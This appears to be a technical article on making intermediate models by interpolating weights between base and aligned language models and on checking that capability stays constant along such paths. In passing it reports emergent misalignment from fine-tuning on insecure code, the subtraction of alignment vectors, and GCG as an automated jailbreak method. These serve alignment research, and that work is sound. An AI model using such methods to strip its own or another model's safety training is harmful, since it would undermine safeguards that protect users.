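# Measuring whether capability stays constant when a model's alignment is varied by moving its weights

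## What a weight path is and why capability must be held fixed on it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in current models) that training adjusts. Developers train the network in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or fragment across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good replies. Preference training uses judgements about which of several replies is best. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict those judgements and its predictions serve as the reward. Safety training teaches the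 model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content, often with the same methods and some of the same data, so the stages overlap in practice.

The term "aligned model" covers the result of any of these later stages. Alignment itself is defined more loosely. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, but concede that all three criteria are somewhat subjective.

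A researcher studying what alignment does to a model typically has two versions of it, one from before alignment training and one from after, and cannot get a version a third of the way along without repeating the training. Creating an intermediate version by moving the weights directly takes little compute.

### The path and its arithmetic

Alignment training normally leaves the architecture alone, so every weight in the base model has a counterpart in the aligned one. Subtracting the first list of numbers from the second gives the alignment vector, and adding a chosen fraction of that vector to the starting model gives a new model:

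θ(λ) = θ_start + λ(θ_end − θ_start)

Here θ is the full list of weights, and λ, the mixing coefficient, is the position on the path. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a "task vector" as the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its pretrained original. An alignment vector is a task vector whose task is alignment.

Suppose a toy model has two weights. They are (2.0, −1.0) in the base version and (2.4, −1.6) in the aligned version, so the alignment vector is (0.4, −0.6).

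| λ | Weights | Position |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (1.8, −0.7) | Negation: from the base model, away from the aligned one |
| 0 | (2.0, −1.0) | Base model |
| 0.5 | (2.2, −1.3) | Interpolation: halfway between the two |
| 1 | (2.4, −1.6) | Aligned model |
| 1.5 | (2.6, −1.9) | Extrapolation: past the aligned model |

Researchers can also apply the vector to a model it did not come from, provided the architecture matches. Adding it to a third model with weights (1.0, 3.0) gives (1.4, 2.4), and subtracting it gives (0.6, 3.6). Subtracting the full vector from the aligned model just gives back the base model, so researchers who want a new model have to subtract it from the base model or a different model. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, list the safety uses of subtraction so far as reducing toxicity, untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination.

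*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) uses a path from base to aligned model for two model families, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. Along the path, λ runs from 0 (the pretrained model) to 1 (the official instruction-tuned release). The main results use spherical interpolation, which follows a curved path, with a straight path as a check. Making the intermediate models required no training or GPUs.

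The arithmetic is exact for the weights but not for the model's behaviour. A network is highly nonlinear in its parameters, and the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combining task vectors can produce behaviour that no simple linear model would predict. A model at λ = 0.5 has weights halfway between the endpoints, but it need not be half as aligned. It may even be worse than both endpoints at everything if a loss barrier (a rise in prediction error between two good models) lies across the path. Because λ specifies only a position on the path, the alignment at each position has to be measured.

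### The experiment that creates the need

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Anyone who releases a model that others will fine-tune therefore needs to know whether earlier alignment training makes it harder or easier to push into misalignment. Alignment training might help a model resist the change, or its effects might be superficial and easily removed by further training, in which case the most aligned models would have the most alignment to lose.

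One experiment is to take models that differ in alignment, fine-tune them all on the same harmful data and compare the damage. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, come close to this with GPT-4o and twelve open models. Models that started with higher alignment scores lost more alignment during training on insecure code (r = −0.60, p = 0.002). But larger models also showed a wider gap in misalignment between the version trained on insecure code and a control version trained on secure code (r = 0.67, p = 0.012).

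The correlation with initial alignment held after they controlled for model size. I would not rely on it, though, and they don't fully rely on it either. A score that starts high has further to fall, which by itself pushes this kind of correlation downward. And when they replaced the raw loss with the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions, initial alignment did not significantly predict that gap (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Highly aligned models may simply lose more alignment under any fine-tuning.

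Size is also a poor stand-in for capability, since models with the same number of parameters can differ widely in what they can do. It may not even predict susceptibility consistently. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and found no clear relation between size and susceptibility. But their largest model has 70 billion parameters, and the correlation in Schreiber and Goldstein's data comes mainly from models above 200 billion, so the two results may be compatible.

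Comparing a base model with its own aligned version holds size constant. Schreiber and Goldstein tested a few such pairs, and the results conflict. On a ten-point alignment scale, the gap between insecure-code and secure-code versions was larger for DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.06 and 4.42 in two runs) than for its base model (1.34 and 2.29). For Qwen3-30B, the gap was larger for the base model (0.34 and 1.00, against 0.29 and 0.24). Even a consistent pattern would have been hard to interpret, because an aligned model usually differs from its base model in measured capability as well as in alignment.

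*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares the ordinary GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version, whose developers had filtered refusals out of its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, both versions were misaligned to a similar degree. Under reinforcement learning with the reasoning model o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. So the effect of prior alignment may depend on the kind of later training, and comparing only two versions cannot show whether the effect grows steadily with the amount of alignment.

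Another OpenAI group varied the alignment training itself. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard training mix with conversations that reward traits such as honesty and caution, and trained a baseline model on the standard mix alone with the same amount of compute. After later training on unsafe medical answers, the model trained with the added conversations kept more of its alignment than the baseline did. The researchers say further work is needed to isolate the sources of the effect. Equal compute does not guarantee equal capability, and each extra level of alignment would require another training run.

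Differences in capability could explain apparent differences in misalignment in two ways. A more capable starting model may learn the harmful data faster or generalise further from it. Harmful fine-tuning can also damage capability, and a judge may then mistake a confused answer for a malicious one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that such misalignment may be entangled with catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.67 percentage points of capability, and they flag its score as possibly confounded. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much (5.85 points) but was only moderately susceptible, so capability loss cannot be the whole explanation.

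A weight path could allow a cleaner experiment. The experimenter makes models at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, fine-tunes each on the same harmful data, and plots the resulting misalignment against each model's starting alignment. All five models share an architecture, a size and a pretraining history. If they also start out equally capable, then starting capability cannot explain why some lose more alignment than others.

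### Alignment tax, displayed capability and latent capability

One reason to doubt that capability stays constant as alignment varies is the alignment tax, a loss of performance on other tasks caused by alignment training. Askell and colleagues treat this tax as a general concern about alignment work. They tested for it with a prompt instead of training, placing fourteen sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before the task. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code.

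Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the tax of actual training as the drop in performance from the instruction-tuned model to the same model after RLHF. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, but common-sense question answering improved before it declined. The size and even the sign of the tax can therefore depend on the task and on how far training has gone. The tax also depends on the starting point, and this measurement excludes any effect instruction tuning had already had on the base model.

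A model's score can fall without the model losing an ability. Askell and colleagues found that an alignment prompt slightly lowered accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but changes in the test's formatting moved accuracy by much more. Displayed capability is the score a model gets under a given prompt, decoding method (the rule for picking words from the model's probabilities) and grader. Latent capability is what the model can do once format, willingness and prompting no longer limit it. A base model that solves a problem and then continues into an invented second problem may get no marks from a grader that takes the last number in the text as the answer. An aligned model that refuses a harmless chemistry question also gets no marks. In both cases displayed capability is below latent capability, and alignment training can change the gap without changing latent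 capability.

We can directly observe only displayed capability. Latent capability is probably more relevant to the susceptibility experiment, because the harmful fine-tuning will train every model on the path to use the same answer format anyway.

### The claim under test

"Capability stays constant along the path" is too vague to test. A testable version has two conditions. Write C(λ) for capability and A(λ) for alignment at position λ, each on a named measure:

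- |C(λ) − C(λ_ref)| < δ for every λ in the stated range
- |A(λ_high) − A(λ_low)| ≥ m between the two ends of that range

The reference point λ_ref is usually one of the endpoints. The equivalence margin δ is the largest capability difference that still counts as constant, and m is the smallest change in alignment that would make the path useful. Researchers have to fix both δ and m before they see the results, because these choices can determine the conclusion. For example, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors from an image model, and its accuracy on a control task fell from 75.5% to 72.9%, which they describe as little change. This 2.6-point drop counts as constant capability if δ is three points but not if it is two.

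Their experiment on toxic text shows why both conditions need measuring. They tried several ways of making GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic, and tracked its perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to do badly on toxic text (gradient ascent) | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
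| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |

Only the subtracted toxicity vector changes behaviour substantially while changing perplexity little. Gradient ascent has the best toxicity score but destroys the model, and the random vector has the best perplexity score but changes nothing.

The alignment and capability measures also have to measure different things, which is difficult to achieve. Askell and colleagues say they made no effort to separate alignment from capability in their evaluation, and larger models did somewhat better on it even without the alignment prompt. Their honesty items probably mixed the two most, because they partly reward accuracy. With such a measure, alignment could appear to change along a path where only knowledge changed.

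### The benchmarks

Most capability measurements on weight paths come from a few public benchmarks, which have two main scoring methods. Likelihood scoring checks which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability to, without generating any text. Generative scoring extracts an answer from a reply the model writes.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects, with up to ten options | Letter extracted from written reasoning; sometimes likelihood |
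| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options | Likelihood, or an extracted letter |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 varied reasoning tasks, chosen because earlier models did worse on them than people | Exact match on the final answer, often after written steps; sometimes likelihood |
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | Final answer extracted and compared with the correct one |
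| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | Exact match on the final number |
| IFEval | Requests with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | Rule-based programs check each instruction |

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* uses all of these except GSM8K. Domingues and colleagues use GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions.

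A constant score on one of these benchmarks is informative only if the score could have changed. Guessing gets about 25% on GPQA, so a small model that stays near 25% along the whole path gives no evidence of constant ability. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, which instruction tuning trains. On a path from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, a rise in the IFEval score is therefore partly the intended change in behaviour, and averaging it into a capability score can hide a fall in mathematics or knowledge.

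## Choosing the endpoints, the path and the control paths

An alignment vector contains everything that changed between its two endpoints. If the training also taught the model mathematics, moving along the vector adds mathematical skill as well as alignment. So whether capability can stay constant depends largely on the choice of endpoints.

### The endpoints

| Start → end | What changes besides alignment | Range of alignment | Availability |
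|---|---|---|---|
| Base → instruct | Chat format, style, refusals, often maths and code skills | Wide | Public for many model families |
| Supervised → preference-trained | Length and style of replies, plus any skill the preference data reward | Moderate | Public for open pipelines |
| Instruct → instruct with added safety training | Refusals, including refusals of harmless requests | Narrow, since the starting model already refuses a good deal | Usually needs a new training run |
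| Helpful-only → helpful and harmless | Refusals, and the amount of training data | Possibly wide, but only for harmlessness | Rare |

The path from a base model to an instruct model, the developer's finished assistant after every later stage of training, is the easiest to obtain but isolates alignment worst. The public training recipe for OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), illustrates this. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns that recipe. It starts with instruction tuning, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), followed by preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. The names of the RLVR datasets include "GSM", "MATH" and "IF" (instruction following), which are also what the GSM8K, MATH and IFEval benchmarks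 test. If those scores rise between base and instruct, part of the rise is probably new skill, and correcting for answer format will not remove it.

Outsiders can't check this for most public instruct models, because the developers release the weights without the training data. Sometimes the base model isn't released either, as *Olmo 3* (2025) notes of Qwen3-32B. It names Marin, Apertus and Olmo as fully open releases, which include their data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public chains from base through SFT and DPO to the final model for OLMo-2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3 at 7 billion and OLMo-3.1 at 32 billion. For a study of weight paths, this documentation matters more than the model's strength.

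If the checkpoint from each training stage is public, a researcher can start the path at the SFT model and end it at the DPO model. Both models already use the chat format, and the difference between their weights doesn't include changes from the RLVR stage. Training on the preference data may still reinforce correct mathematics or following formatting instructions, so the researcher has to inspect the data.

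The DPO step is large enough to change behaviour measurably. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick answers at random in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. They scored the results by total-variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo-2-7B, the mean distance was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. DPO increased the distance about as much as SFT did. However, the task does not measure alignment, and the effect of DPO may depend on the SFT that preceded it.

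Some evidence also suggests that preference training alters a model's internal representations less than SFT does. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the representations behind two faults, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). SFT substantially altered the inherited representations, while reward-based training mostly kept them and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. Neither fault is a capability, so this is only a weak reason to expect benchmark scores to change less between SFT and DPO than between base and SFT.

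A helpful-only model and its harmless counterpart would isolate one part of alignment better still. OpenAI has not released the weights of its helpful-only GPT-4o, but Ai2 has published a pair close to this. *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT* is Llama-3.1-8B trained on the full Tülu 3 mixture of example conversations. *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data*, judging by its name, is the same model trained without the safety examples, though it may still have learned some refusals from the rest of the mixture. Because Ai2 trained the safer model from Llama rather than from the model without safety data, the difference between their weights also includes whatever differs between any two training runs.

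For a study of harmlessness, the Tülu pair is the best public choice, provided the two models differ enough on a safety measure. For alignment in the broader sense that includes honesty and helpfulness, the path from SFT to DPO in an OLMo chain is better. Adding safety training to an instruct model gives the researcher full control over the data, but it requires a training run and may change alignment too little to be useful. The path from base to instruct is still worth running as a second path for its range of alignment, as long as the researcher doesn't attribute its capability changes to alignment alone.

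### Mixing the weights

Researchers usually make the intermediate models with MergeKit, an open-source toolkit described in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024). It pairs the source models' weight matrices by name and applies a chosen rule to each pair. The simplest rule is linear interpolation, the straight-line formula given earlier.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) moves along an arc instead of a straight line. It first treats the weights of each model as one long vector and finds the angle φ between the two vectors:

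cos φ = (θ_start · θ_end) / (‖θ_start‖ ‖θ_end‖)

It then combines them with coefficients that depend on the angle:

θ(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)φ) / sin φ] θ_start + [sin(λφ) / sin φ] θ_end

The rule can use one angle for the whole model or, as in *SimMerge* (2026), a separate angle for each layer. It is meant to stop the weights from shrinking. If two vectors point in very different directions, the vector halfway along the straight line between them is much shorter than either.

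That problem hardly arises between a model and its own fine-tuned version, because their weights are usually almost parallel. In the toy model above, the weights (2.0, −1.0) and (2.4, −1.6) are about 7 degrees apart, so the SLERP midpoint, (2.204, −1.303), is very close to the linear midpoint, (2.2, −1.3). *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) switches to linear interpolation when the vectors are nearly parallel.

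The two rules can also reach similar models at different values of λ. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) shows that, for unit vectors, linear interpolation followed by rescaling traces the same arc as SLERP, but equal steps in λ no longer give equal steps in angle. A fair comparison of two mixing rules therefore matches models on measured alignment, not λ.

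Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, report a larger difference between methods. They tried to make medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B safe by adding the full alignment vector and the full domain vector to the base model. SLERP between the domain model and the aligned model scored about 10% lower on safety. They suggest that changing all the parameters causes interference. A simpler explanation is that interpolating between the two models applies only part of the alignment vector, while their addition applies all of it.

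DARE-TIES combines two procedures. DARE sets a random fraction p of the vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average change the same. TIES resolves conflicts between several vectors by keeping, for each weight, only the values with the dominant sign. A path between a model and its aligned version has only one vector, so TIES has no conflicts to resolve and only DARE changes the vector.

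If DARE drops half the entries, the rate that Thakkar and colleagues use, the toy vector (0.4, −0.6) might become (0.8, 0), and the model at λ = 1 would be (2.8, −1.0) instead of (2.4, −1.6). Dropping a fraction p of the entries adds an error whose typical size is √(p/(1 − p)) times that of the applied change, so at p = 0.5 the error is as large as the change. A DARE-TIES path therefore does not end at the released aligned model. It is useful for checking whether a result holds despite noise, but it should not be the main path.

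A last option is to give each layer its own coefficient. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) does this when merging Qwen2.5 instruct models with Portuguese versions, using a sequence of coefficients that varies with depth. Researchers can still vary a single parameter λ by setting the coefficient of layer l to λ raised to a fixed power k_l, which leaves both endpoints unchanged. But if they tune the powers until a benchmark score stays flat, as they might to reduce the alignment tax, the flat score is no longer evidence that capability was constant. They then need to measure capability on a benchmark they didn't use for tuning.

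Where developers publish intermediate checkpoints, these also form a path. Ai2 publishes them for OLMo-3.1-32B's supervised stage, for example at step 1,375. These models have no mixing artefacts, but an earlier checkpoint has also been trained on fewer examples. They are most useful for checking whether a capability change on the straight path also occurs during training.

### What has to travel with the weights

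The weights are only part of a working model. The Tülu model without safety data comes with separate files for its general configuration, generation settings, tokenizer and special markers. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), MergeKit does not merge or edit a checkpoint's configuration files. A researcher can therefore mix the weights correctly and still test the wrong model. The following need checking:

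- **Tokenizer.** It splits text into numbered pieces. If alignment training added new pieces, the two models' embedding tables (the weights that represent each piece) differ in size, and subtraction has no counterpart for the extra rows. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) names the tokenizer's source explicitly in its merging recipe, which is a good habit.
- **Chat template.** It wraps a request in markers that show who is speaking. A base model may have barely learned those markers, so using them can lower scores near λ = 0 for reasons unrelated to ability.
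- **Stop tokens.** They end a reply. Without the right ones, even an aligned model can run on past its answer as a base model does.
- **Generation settings.** Temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is), maximum length and similar settings must be identical at every point.
- **Embeddings and output layer.** *LLMTailor* found that MergeKit's layer-by-layer merging leaves these out. If they stay fixed while everything else moves, the path misses one of its ends.
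- **Normalisation.** The recipe in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* rescales the mixing coefficients by their sum. With several vectors this is harmless, but with a single alignment vector it divides λ by λ and turns every point into the same model.
- **Numerical precision.** The common bfloat16 format can only store values about 0.016 apart near 2.0, so it rounds away very small changes. It is safer to mix at 32-bit precision and round once at the end.

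Researchers can catch most of these errors by building the models at λ = 0 and λ = 1 with the merging tool, as if they were intermediate points, and checking that they score the same as the released models. A sudden jump in score at the end of a path is a reason to run this test. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, for instance, Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score rises from 39% at λ = 0.9 to 73% for the released instruct model, which could be a real threshold or a mismatch in configuration.

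The prompt can cause the same kind of jump. When Jang and colleagues gave every model the same plain-text prompt with three worked examples, the total-variation distance rose from 0.198 for the base Qwen2.5-7B to 0.459 for the instruct model. When they tested the same instruct model through its chat template, the distance was 0.540. Someone who switched to the chat template only at λ = 1 would have wrongly attributed an extra 0.081 to the weights. For OLMo-2's SFT model, the two formats gave almost the same result (0.317 and 0.321), so the size of the error is hard to guess in advance.

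No prompt format is neutral, because plain text with examples suits a base model and a chat template suits an aligned one. Researchers who want results in both formats should evaluate the whole path twice, once with each format.

### Three control paths

If capability falls by four points along the alignment path, the cause might be the alignment content, but it might also be the size of the weight change, fine-tuning in a chat format, or further training of any kind. Each control path tests one of these other explanations.

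**A random direction.** For each layer, the researcher draws random numbers and scales them to the same overall size as the alignment vector in that layer. If capability falls on this path too, the weights have moved so far that even arbitrary changes do damage, and a similar fall on the alignment path is weak evidence about alignment. If capability stays constant, the result is much less informative. This control is easy to run, but most paths will pass it because a random direction mostly misses the few directions that training uses. In a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically only about 1/4,096. As expected, the random vector that Ilharco and colleagues added to GPT-2 changed neither toxicity nor perplexity.

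A **benign fine-tune** starts from the same model and uses the same chat format, number of examples, reply lengths and optimiser settings, but replaces the alignment content with ordinary conversations. A capability change on this path would show that the format or the training itself has an effect. Subtracting this change from the change on the alignment path gives the best available estimate of the alignment content's effect. The estimate is imperfect because ordinary conversations also teach helpfulness and may teach skills, so researchers need to measure alignment on this path too.

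*Follow the Gradient* (2026) shows how much a matched control can matter. It compares Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on a full dataset, on the dataset with random examples removed, and on a version filtered for safety. GCG is an automated method for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and a lower GCG score means a safer model.

| Training data | GCG | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 47.7 ± 0.7 | 19.8 ± 2.5 | 37.2 ± 7.4 |
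| Random removal | 52.0 ± 2.1 | 21.3 ± 1.2 | 45.2 ± 0.7 |
| Safety filter | 37.0 ± 1.5 | 22.4 ± 0.7 | 46.1 ± 1.4 |

The safety filter seems to improve IFEval by nearly nine points compared with the full dataset, but the gain over random removal is only 0.9 points, which is within the reported spread. Safety improves in both comparisons. The ±7.4 on the full dataset also shows how misleading a single training run could have been.

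**Continued pretraining.** The researcher trains the starting model further on ordinary text, with no requests and replies, for about as many words as the alignment training used. A change in capability would show that extra text alone can add knowledge or cause forgetting. This control matters most for the path from base to instruct. If further pretraining on mathematical text improves mathematics as much as the main path does, the main path's improvement probably comes from its data and not from learning to be an assistant. Jang and colleagues use Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues from the Qwen2.5 base, as a ready-made control, but it was trained on trillions of extra tokens, far more than alignment training uses. A purpose-made run can match the amount of text used in alignment training, and its text needs screening for instruction-like material.

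### A short protocol

1. Choose a documented pair, such as an OLMo SFT model and its DPO successor, and record the exact version of every file. Measure alignment at both ends first. If the difference is smaller than m, choose another pair before running any capability benchmark.
2. Build eleven models by linear interpolation, from λ = 0 to λ = 1 in steps of 0.1. A coarser grid can miss where the change happens: on Jang and colleagues' path from the OLMo-2 base to its SFT model, the distance barely moved between λ = 0 and 0.25 (0.236 and 0.234), then rose from 0.274 at 0.75 to 0.317 at 1. For an expensive follow-up such as harmful fine-tuning, pick about five of the eleven, spaced by measured alignment.
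3. Run the configuration test at both ends.
4. Fix one prompt format, one set of worked examples and one set of generation settings for all eleven models, including both ends. If a second format seems necessary, repeat the whole path with it.
5. Linear mixing involves no randomness, so it needs no seeds (the numbers that start a random process). Use at least three for sampled answers, for random directions and for each control that requires training.
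6. Run the random direction and the benign fine-tune at the same values of λ, and add continued pretraining when the path starts from a base model.

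## Checking the path for loss barriers

Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a useless one, so researchers need to check that the models between the endpoints still work as language models before running any benchmark. The check that takes the least compute uses the loss, which is the average negative log-probability a model gives to each actual next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, so a rise of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

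### Two formulas for the barrier

The standard definition comes from image classification. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of a network from the same weights, with the training images in a different random order for each copy. They then tested 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two. Their barrier height is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the endpoints. With L(λ) as the loss of the model at position λ, the same formula for loss is:

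B_mean = max over λ of L(λ) − ½[L(0) + L(1)]

Two models are linearly mode connected if the error barrier between them is about zero. Frankle and colleagues count any barrier below 2% error as zero, to allow for noise.

Subtracting the mean makes sense for two copies with nearly equal error. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, write that condition into their definition. The endpoints of an alignment path often violate it. Suppose the base model has a loss of 2.00 on web text and the aligned model 2.60, and consider two possible paths between them:

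| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | B_mean | B_line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.45 | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Path B | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

B_mean is 0.30 for both, although the loss on path A only rises steadily from one endpoint to the other, while on path B the first quarter of the way causes most of the damage. The last column uses a different formula, which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, credit to Entezari and colleagues. It compares each model with the loss expected at its own position:

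B_line = max over λ of { L(λ) − [(1 − λ)L(0) + λL(1)] }

B_line is the better measure for alignment paths, but it can understate a hump if the loss dips first. If the losses along a path are 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.8 and 2.0, B_line is only 0.1, even though the middle model's loss is 0.3 higher than its neighbours'. Juneja and colleagues' convexity gap avoids this by taking the largest B_line over all sub-segments of the path. For eleven models, this means computing B_line for 55 pairs of endpoints, which requires no new evaluations.

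### Why a shared starting point matters

Independently trained networks usually fail this test, partly because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Take a network with two hidden units:

y = v₁·max(0, u₁x) + v₂·max(0, u₂x)

With u = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the output is y = x. Swapping the two units gives u = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), and the output is still y = x. But the average of the two sets of weights is all zeros, so the midpoint outputs 0 for every input. Transformers have more symmetries of this kind. For example, swapping attention heads leaves the output unchanged, and so does rotating the internal coordinates if every layer compensates.

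Two copies of a network can have a loss barrier between them even if they start from identical random weights. When Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each of their larger classifiers this way, error on the path between the copies rose to the level of guessing. The barrier disappeared once the copies shared the first 3% of training for a small network on the CIFAR-10 images, and the first 20% for ResNet-50 on the much larger ImageNet. A base model and its aligned version share all of pretraining.

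The small size of the weight change probably helps too. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2022) argues that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network's outputs change almost linearly with them. Mixing the weights should then have nearly the same effect as mixing the outputs, and on GPT-2 Large the two kinds of mixing gave almost identical curves.

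Most connectivity experiments link two models trained separately from a common parent. An alignment path links a parent to a model trained from it, which should be easier to do without a loss barrier. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Goodfellow and colleagues that loss falls without significant peaks on the line from a network's initial weights to its trained ones. That result concerns loss on the trained task, so a capability the training did not target could behave differently.

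### Results for language models

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. As they interpolated between the two copies' weights, the tone of the generated text shifted smoothly and its perplexity stayed flat. They then interpolated between DistilGPT-2 and a model with the same architecture that they had trained from scratch on different text. Every intermediate model failed at basic language tasks.

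The perplexity figures need careful interpretation because they measure how well a larger GPT-2 predicts the generated text, not how well each model predicts held-out text. Some of the failed mixtures had *lower* perplexity than the endpoints. These mixtures also produced much less varied word sequences, so they were probably repeating themselves, which makes text easy to predict.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, varied the training conditions one at a time, mostly with the model T5-base, and tested 24 mixtures of each pair's weights. With full fine-tuning, the two copies stayed connected when they saw the data in different orders, when their starting weights had different random noise added, and even when they trained on separate halves of a dataset. With adapter tuning, which trains small added modules and freezes everything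 else, performance dropped sharply between copies whose modules started from different random values. Connectivity also worsened when one copy trained for longer than the other.

Two models trained from the same checkpoint can still have a loss barrier between them. Juneja and colleagues studied copies of BERT, an early Google language model, that differed only in data order and in the starting values of a small output layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had broadly similar accuracy on ordinary test questions, but some had learned a shortcut, accepting any sentence that reused the words of the first. The loss on ordinary questions rose to a barrier along the line between a copy that relied heavily on this shortcut and one that did not. It stayed low between copies of the same kind. The two groups also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy,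 so the difference in strategy may not fully explain the barrier. Still, the result shows that two models with similar scores can solve a task in different ways and have worse models between them.

Continual pretraining trains a finished model further on new text, using much more data than a typical fine-tune. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, on biomedical papers, then reviews, computer science papers and news. They fine-tuned the original and each updated version on the same chemistry task and interpolated between the resulting weights. Performance dropped slightly near the midpoint, compared with a large drop for a RoBERTa trained from scratch. The drop was larger after the second domain than after the fourth, so the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount of training. This is encouraging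 for paths that start from a base model, though RoBERTa-base is tiny by current standards.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured barriers between separately pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters. They then changed each model's weights without changing its function, choosing changes that lowered the loss along the path between the two models. The table gives the barrier in WikiText loss, calculated with B_mean, which is acceptable here because the endpoints have similar losses.

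| Pair | Difference in training | Barrier before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Original or deduplicated text | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Original or deduplicated text | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | Two different web datasets | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | Two separately trained releases | 8.10 | 1.53 |

For Pythia-1B, a barrier of 4.60 means that perplexity is about 1,760 at the midpoint, compared with 17.7 at the endpoints. So neither larger size nor a shared architecture guarantees that two models are connected. A researcher who accidentally pairs an aligned model with the wrong base model should see a barrier of this size.

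Kiss and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction. They matched the hidden units of separately trained image classifiers and moved 10% of the way from one to the other. For networks 16 times the standard width, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, though accuracy fell closer to the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain. If alignment paths behave similarly, an intermediate model could slightly outscore both endpoints without having learned anything new. But the evidence comes from image classifiers, and 0.18 points is smaller than any practical equivalence margin.

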